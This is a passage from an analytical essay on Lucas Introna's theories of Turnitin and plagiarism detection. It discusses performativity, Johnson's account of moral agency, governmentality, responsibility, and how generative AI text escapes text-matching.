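| Practices | Writing first and thinking afterwards; patch-writing | Submitting every essay and reading a coloured report |
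| Ways of talking | Reuse is efficient and starting from scratch is wasteful | Plagiarism is copied expression; software levels the playing field |

In the first column, the word processor's designers may have wanted only to make editing easier. But the function reached people who already admired efficiency, and their talk of reuse made pasting seem reasonable. As more of them pasted, the idea of what an author does began to change, which made pasting more acceptable. Introna argues that no single row explains the outcome, so a ban on pasting would not remove the pressure for efficiency, nor would a lecture on authorship remove the paste command from computers.

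Turnitin is performative in a similar way. Introna argues that "original work" has come to mean work in which Turnitin can find no match, even though the software seems only to report on essays. Fifteen years after his article, in the same journal, Stoneman and Packer (2026) argue in *Writing for Machines, Formatting Originality* that services such as Turnitin and Grammarly change what counts as authorship and originality. The idea has lasted, but showing how far the software has changed students' and teachers' views would require evidence from them over time.

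### Johnson's alternative

Introna developed this theory against philosophers who trace all agency back to people. In 2006 the American philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She uses a standard account on which behaviour counts as action, and so is open to moral judgement, if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intention to act.
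2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The agent's internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first. An intention to act comes from freedom, which is why two people can share the same beliefs and desires and only one of them acts. Some programs learn and surprise their programmers, but she says we cannot know whether this unpredictability is anything like human freedom.

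Johnson doesn't treat technology as neutral, and wants moral judgement to cover the designer, the user and the device itself, which she describes as "poised" to behave in a certain way. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, neither the designer nor the soldier who buried it meant to kill that child, but the designer made it explode under pressure and the soldier chose the field. Johnson worries that calling computers independent agents separates their behaviour from the people who made them, so that technology seems to develop by itself and nobody thinks to ask for a better design.

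Johnson wasn't writing about Turnitin, but her view explains well how a fair-minded teacher's use of it can lead to an unfair result, without denying that teachers and software exist separately. The designers chose what counts as a match, the software is set up to flag it, and the teacher relies on a system she doesn't fully understand. Johnson calls that kind of use "risky behavior", even if the user means no harm.

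Introna accepts that society has good reasons to hold people responsible, but he replies that these reasons don't show that agency *originates* in people. He is right, since a belief can be useful without being true. But Johnson also has an independent argument from freedom, and Introna answers it only by saying that free human agency is itself controversial. He cites Foucault, who held that people's intentions come from the systems of knowledge and power that form them. That may weaken Johnson's first condition, but an important difference remains, since the teacher, unlike Turnitin, can give reasons for an accusation, see that they were bad and apologise.

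Introna is more convincing when he says that responsibility is hard to assign in practice. In 2016 he gave the example of apps that collect personal data. The providers say users consented, and the users say the terms made no sense to them. He wrote that agency "is continually being displaced", and he returned to responsibility in a 2025 article. Johnson could answer that we can judge what the providers and the users each did.

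Brey (2014), in the same book as Introna's chapter, takes a position between them. He treats artefacts as "moral factors", parts of a network that affect whether the outcome is good or bad. He reserves moral agency for people, though he allows that some future robots may resemble moral agents. This view seems to give Introna most of what he needs to criticise Turnitin.

### Changing what can't be separated

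In *Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design*, Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma (2012) raise another, more practical objection to describing people and technology in organisations as inseparable, or "entangled". They argue that nobody can take an entangled system apart and rearrange it, because it has no separate parts, which makes it hard for a designer to tell what to change. They prefer "imbrication", in which human and material agencies depend on each other but keep their own form, like overlapping roof tiles that a builder can still lift out individually.

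Introna's own work is on both sides of this debate. Introna and Hayes (2011) use "imbrication" and describe a human actor, the Greek student, and a non-human one, the detection system. In the 2014 chapter, Introna calls the social and the technical "ontologically inseparable", meaning that neither exists as such without the other. Niemimaa (2013), in *Imbrications or Constitutive Entanglements*, thinks the two camps often misunderstand each other because they start from different philosophies. He connects imbrication with critical realism, which holds that things exist and have powers of their own whatever we know about them, and entanglement with Barad's theory. If Niemimaa is right, the practical objection can't settle the debate, because an inconvenient theory may still be true.

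Introna answers the objection with another of Barad's ideas, the "agential cut", a boundary that people draw within a situation for a particular purpose. His four headings are such cuts. A researcher can study the software separately for a while without believing that it ever exists separately, as Introna did when he tested Turnitin.

This reply works, but if researchers and designers can always make a cut when they need one, inseparability makes little difference to what they do. Someone who believed in imbrication could have run the same tests and reached the same conclusions about the software. Turnitin's designers also didn't need a theory of agency to add subscription journals to the database.

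The theory does more to widen the range of things people might change. Introna wants designers to build better values into software and make its workings visible. He also wants universities to ask questions that a designer concentrating on the matching algorithm could easily miss, such as why they assess students by essay and how education came to look like something students buy. He calls this inquiry "disclosive archaeology", after Foucault's studies of what makes a form of knowledge possible at a given time.

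Introna advises working continually on the technology, identities, practices and ways of talking, all at the same time, because every change may affect people in unexpected ways. This is a sensible warning against quick fixes, but it doesn't help a university with a limited budget choose between better software, smaller classes and a writing course.

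## Turnitin as a way of governing students, 2016 to 2026

Introna wanted universities to work on technology, identities, practices and ways of talking all at once, but his next paper on Turnitin, *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, is mostly about identities. In it, he asks what kind of writer a student becomes when software checks every essay. He had tried out some of the ideas in May 2013 at "Governing Algorithms", a New York University conference. NYU Law reports that he spoke on "Algorithms, Performativity and Governability" and distinguished an algorithm's code from its "doing".

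Much of the paper comes from Introna's earlier work. He describes fingerprinting again, repeats that Turnitin separates skilful copiers from unskilful ones, and still holds that agency is "never owned or original to any actor". But unequal detection, the main subject of his research with Hayes, now takes up only a few sentences. He is more concerned that students will come to think of good writing as writing that Turnitin can't detect.

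Introna also declines to take "a normative view on the issue of plagiarism as such", whereas he and Hayes had called detection unfair and told universities what to do about it. But he doesn't sound neutral when he contrasts students who produce undetected texts with students who develop as learners of a discipline. He clearly prefers the second group.

The reference list contains only one of his earlier works, a 2000 article on search engines with Helen Nissenbaum, and none of his papers on plagiarism. In a note, he mentions "preliminary experimental research" on how Turnitin behaves but doesn't say where he published it, so readers who want to check the claim about skilful copiers have to find the tests themselves.

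### What an algorithm does

Introna begins with the bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. Suppose a university wants to rank the marks 52, 71 and 64 from highest to lowest. The program compares neighbouring marks and swaps any pair in the wrong order. It swaps 52 with 71, then 52 with 64, which gives 71, 64, 52. The next pass makes no swaps, so the program stops.

Introna picks out the one line of the program that compares two numbers. The line compares them so that the program can swap them, the program swaps them to sort the marks, and somebody sorts the marks to allocate something, such as an award for the best student. All of these are true descriptions of what is going on. The line also depends on earlier steps to supply the two numbers. Introna likens this to a melody, which doesn't exist in any single note.

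What an algorithm "does" therefore depends on where one stops the description. The same choice determines whether the actor is the code, the programmer or the administrator who hands out the award. These stopping points are the "agential cuts" that Introna had borrowed from Karen Barad.

The example helps explain the old disagreement about what Turnitin does. The company says its service only matches text, which is true if the description stops there. But the software matches text to produce a percentage, and a university may use that percentage to decide which students to question. Introna goes too far when he says people can choose where the description stops "more or less arbitrarily", because the right place depends on what needs explaining. The matching explains why a quotation raised a student's score, but if she is called before a disciplinary committee, she needs to hear why from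 whoever sent her there.

### Three approaches to governing

Introna shares the common worry that algorithms operate out of sight, but he thinks it matters more that they are performative. He describes three ways to think about governing them.

The first approach is to govern the algorithms themselves. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, for example, called for "open code" that anyone with the right knowledge could examine, and others wanted Google to remove offensive suggestions from its search box. The second approach is to govern people through algorithms, as London does when it uses cameras to read number plates and enforce its congestion charge. *Governance by algorithms*, a 2013 account of the New York conference, makes the same distinction between governance "of" algorithms and governance "by" them.

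The third is governmentality, Foucault's term for governing by shaping how people conduct themselves, through knowledge and techniques more than commands. Introna relies on Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller, two British scholars who applied the idea to psychological tests and accounting. Miller argued that accountants can reduce very different activities to a single financial figure that looks objective and makes the activities comparable. A manager who knows that head office will judge her department by that figure may start to run it with the figure in mind, without anyone ordering her to.

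Applied to Turnitin, the three approaches lead to different questions:

| Approach | A question about Turnitin |
|---|---|
| Governing algorithms | Should Turnitin reveal or change what it counts as a match? |
| Governing through algorithms | Does Turnitin reduce plagiarism, and does it treat students equally? |
| Governmentality | How do students and teachers come to judge writing by Turnitin's percentage? |

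Introna's earlier tests mostly addressed the first two questions. The 2016 paper is about the third, and he answers it in three steps.

### Essays as commodities

Introna first explains why universities came to see copying as a problem that needed governing. He draws on the classicist J. Mira Seo, who studied the Roman poet Martial, a standard reference in histories of plagiarism. Roman poets had mostly performed their work, supported by patrons. Once booksellers sold copies, a poem had a price, and Seo concludes that "plagiarism requires commodification to work".

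Introna thinks that as students pay more for their education and universities compete for them as customers, the essay, too, has become part of a series of exchanges: "academic writing for credit, credit for degree, degree for employment". A university that sells degrees on these terms has to guarantee that each essay belongs to the student who hands it in.

This explains why universities bought software better than it explains why they object to plagiarism. A university that charged no fees would still want to know whether a student understood the subject, and it can't learn that from someone else's essay. The Greek students whom Introna and Hayes interviewed had cheated at public universities, and their complaints were not about fees. One of Introna's notes cites a 1973 article on American students who bought essays from ghostwriters. That was decades before the British fees he gives as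 an example, although American students were often paying for their degrees by then.

### Originality as a number

The second step is the similarity index, the percentage of a submitted text that Turnitin matches to its database. Turnitin coloured the result blue if nothing matched, green up to 24 per cent, yellow from 25 to 49, orange from 50 to 74 and red from 75 up. Introna argues that this percentage works like Miller's financial figure. Judging how a student has used her sources is complicated, but a teacher can compare percentages across a whole class at a glance.

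By Introna's figures, 3,500 higher education institutions submitted 45 million texts to Turnitin in 2013, or about 123,000 a day. His counts of the web pages and academic works in its database nearly match those the University of Western Australia gave in December 2025, so the university's figures were probably about ten years old.

Introna's main example of a teacher is Jim Jacob, a professor of political science who wrote in 2008 that he preferred Turnitin scores between 20 and 35 per cent. Jacob took these as a sign of a solid research paper with plenty of quotations and footnotes. He thought a very low score suggested few sources and a very high one suggested cutting and pasting. The highest he had seen was 85 per cent, for a paper whose first two pages were entirely red. The student had footnoted everything, and Jacob blamed the score less on deliberate plagiarism than on not knowing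 how to write a research paper.

Jacob partly supports Introna, since he has learned to see good writing as a range of percentages. But he fits poorly with the claim that Turnitin makes "original" mean "unmatched". A score of zero would worry him, and his preferred range runs from the green band into the yellow, so he isn't simply following the colours. When he saw the alarming 85 per cent score, he looked at the footnotes and used his own judgement, as Turnitin tells teachers to do.

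Introna says the reports also change how teachers see themselves. A teacher who opens one sees the essay already divided into coloured passages, each of which may need correcting. If many essays look like this, the teacher may feel at fault for setting assignments that are easy to copy. Introna adds that many tutors submit every essay because they wouldn't normally notice skilful copying. He takes this as a sign that they trust the algorithm more than their own expertise. They could equally be judging their limits accurately, since nobody can remember billions of web pages.

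### Students who check themselves

In the third step, students begin to apply the number to themselves. One student, whose draft on the American civil rights movement had scored 57 per cent, asked on an internet forum, "Am I going to get in trouble for this?" Another, on a forum for student midwives, blamed her high score on her reference list and cover page and said she was "probably panicking over nothing". The second student is the better example for Introna, because she seems to have understood what the number measured but was still anxious.

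Some universities let students see their reports before submitting. Jacob did this and said it made his students "partners in policing their own work". Students who couldn't see a report could buy one from WriteCheck, which Turnitin offered at $7.95 a paper. Turnitin therefore sold checks to universities and reassurance to the students they checked. In a testimonial on WriteCheck's website, one customer said it helped find plagiarism and missing citations. Introna reads this as a student paying for a certificate of ownership, but many teachers would be pleased that a student wanted to fix her citations.

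He also mentions students at the University of California, Davis, who gave out pencils with the message "Fill in your own bubble or be in trouble", presumably referring to the bubbles on a multiple-choice answer sheet. This is an example of students policing one another's honesty in exams, and it has little to do with Turnitin.

Other students looked for ways round the software, and the most reliable was to pay a ghostwriter. Introna found a website that charged $300 for a ten-page undergraduate essay within three days. A newly written essay should contain no substantial matches, so by Turnitin's measure it is more original than an honest essay with several long quotations. Introna suggests that detection may be reproducing the attitudes it was supposed to prevent. Missing ghostwritten essays is a weakness of text-matching, but he has no evidence that Turnitin made ghostwriting more common,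 and the 1973 article shows that the idea of paying a ghostwriter predates Turnitin.

The evidence in these two steps consists almost entirely of two forum posts, one professor's remarks and a testimonial from an advertisement. These examples illustrate the argument, but they don't show how many students think this way. Anxious students are also more likely than calm ones to post about their scores.

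Another difficulty is that Introna can fit nearly any reaction into his account. He can say that worried students have internalised the system and that those who try to beat it are responding to it. He could even say that the satisfied users in the Canterbury Christ Church survey had internalised it most completely. The account would be easier to test if it predicted, for instance, that students who have used Turnitin for years define good writing differently from those who never have, but Introna didn't make that comparison.

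Later writers have mostly extended the theory. Ross and Macleod (2018), in *Surveillance, (dis)trust and teaching with plagiarism detection technology*, use Introna's points about commodities and coloured reports to argue that detection damages trust between students and teachers. They say that routine checking shows students that their teachers expect dishonesty, and that students may respond with distrust or disobedience. They don't think a teacher can avoid this by using the software kindly, so they would presumably be unconvinced by Jacob's "partners".

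Their argument is plausible but theoretical. The nearest thing to evidence that lost trust can't be recovered is research by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini on what happens when an economic contract replaces goodwill. Gneezy and Rustichini found that fining parents who collected their children late from day care made lateness more common, and that it stayed more common after the centres dropped the fine. A similarity check is not a fine, so students might react to it differently.

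### Is it enough to open up the algorithm?

Introna still thinks it is useful to find out how algorithms work, as he did with search engines and Turnitin. But he thinks openness is not enough, because it directs too much attention to the algorithm and too little to the practices around it.

Introna is right about this. If Turnitin published its code, added every journal to its database and detected reworded passages as easily as pasted ones, the unfairness to second-language writers might largely disappear. But students could still spend their time worrying about a similarity percentage, and universities would still have to decide whether an essay was a good way to find out what someone had learned.

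However, Introna's most solid results on Turnitin came from examining how the algorithm works. Other people could repeat his tests, and a publisher or programmer could act on the results. The 2016 paper ends with the warning that any attempt to govern algorithms will have unexpected effects and may itself need governing. This is probably true, but it gives a university little guidance on what to do next.

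### Who is responsible

Introna returned to the case with de Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and two other co-authors in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, a 2025 article in the information systems journal *MIS Quarterly*. They argue that the usual idea of responsibility doesn't suit digital systems. On the usual view, a person is responsible for an act if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. With Turnitin, the designers chose what counts as a match years before a student wrote her essay, and her teacher may be using the software only because the university requires it.

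The authors use the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's account of "imputation", the attributing of an act to the person who did it. Ricoeur thought people do this by telling stories that connect events and give everyone a part. The authors describe plagiarism detection as such a story. The idea of the essay as a commodity sets it up. The similarity report then makes the student who copied a cheat, the teacher the person responsible for catching cheats, and the disciplinary committee the guardian of the whole system. Nobody has to assign these parts deliberately, because they follow from how universities use the software.

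In this paper, unlike the 2016 one, the authors make demands of designers and teachers. They ask whether designers equated plagiarism with word-for-word copying because that was what a computer could find, and whether designers should take responsibility for that choice. They want teachers to question their role as detectives and to offer students a different account of what writing and assessment are for. This brings Introna closer to Deborah Johnson, who feared that talk of independent machines would let designers escape judgement. The change is welcome, though teachers who have to use Turnitin can do only so much on their own.

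The article also extends the point about ghostwriters to generative AI. De Vaujany and colleagues say that as academic writing becomes a matter of avoiding detection, students turn to ghostwriters or generative AI for "more creative texts that cannot be detected as preexisting pieces". Text-matching gives a student who has already decided to cheat a reason to prefer new text to pasted text, but it is much less clear that it explains why students use AI in the first place. AI is quick, costs far less than $300 an essay and can help with a difficult subject, which would make it attractive even at a university with no detection software. De Vaujany and colleagues offer no evidence about students' motives.

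### Text that matches nothing

In an article on Turnitin and Grammarly that appeared online in March 2026, Stoneman and Packer argue that the software replaces a reader's interpretation with whatever a machine can process. They say the result is "anticipatory compliance", in which writers adjust their work in advance to suit the software, and that originality becomes "machinic compatibility". This is close to Introna's third step. Because Grammarly suggests changes while a person is still writing, the adjustment can begin well before there is a finished essay to check.

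In *Globalizing Plagiarism and Writing Assessment*, Canzonetta and Kannan (2024) examine Turnitin's expansion into writing assessment around the world and warn that its approach to plagiarism could become a global model.

Generative AI makes it easier to see what is wrong with treating unmatched text as original. Whether a text matches a source and whether the student did the intellectual work are separate questions:

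| | Matches a source | Matches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The student did the work | An essay with many quotations, or an honest piece of patch-writing | An essay in the student's own words |
| Someone or something else did it | A pasted web page | A ghostwritten essay and, probably, most AI-written text |

A language model composes new text, so a long passage will often match no single source. A model may still quote a well-known text or give two students similar answers, and de Vaujany and colleagues provide no figures for how AI-written essays score. But a student who submits an AI-written essay could easily get a lower similarity index than a classmate who wrote his own and quoted generously. Ghostwriting had always made this possible, but AI made it affordable for almost any student.

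This supports Introna's old point that matching text is a poor test of plagiarism, but it raises a problem for his stronger claim that Turnitin has changed what originality means. If universities had come to believe that unmatched text is original, an AI-written essay with a similarity score of zero would satisfy them. Instead they worry about such essays, and Turnitin sells a separate product to detect them. Teachers have evidently cared all along whether the student did the work, even when they only had time to look at the percentage.

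Introna could answer that AI detection is the same governmentality with a different score. A student who once checked that her essay was free of matches may now check that it doesn't sound like a machine, and simplify or roughen her own sentences until the score falls. She would also find this score harder to dispute, because an AI detector has no source to show her. With a similarity report, she can see the matching passage beside its source and point out that she put it in quotation marks.
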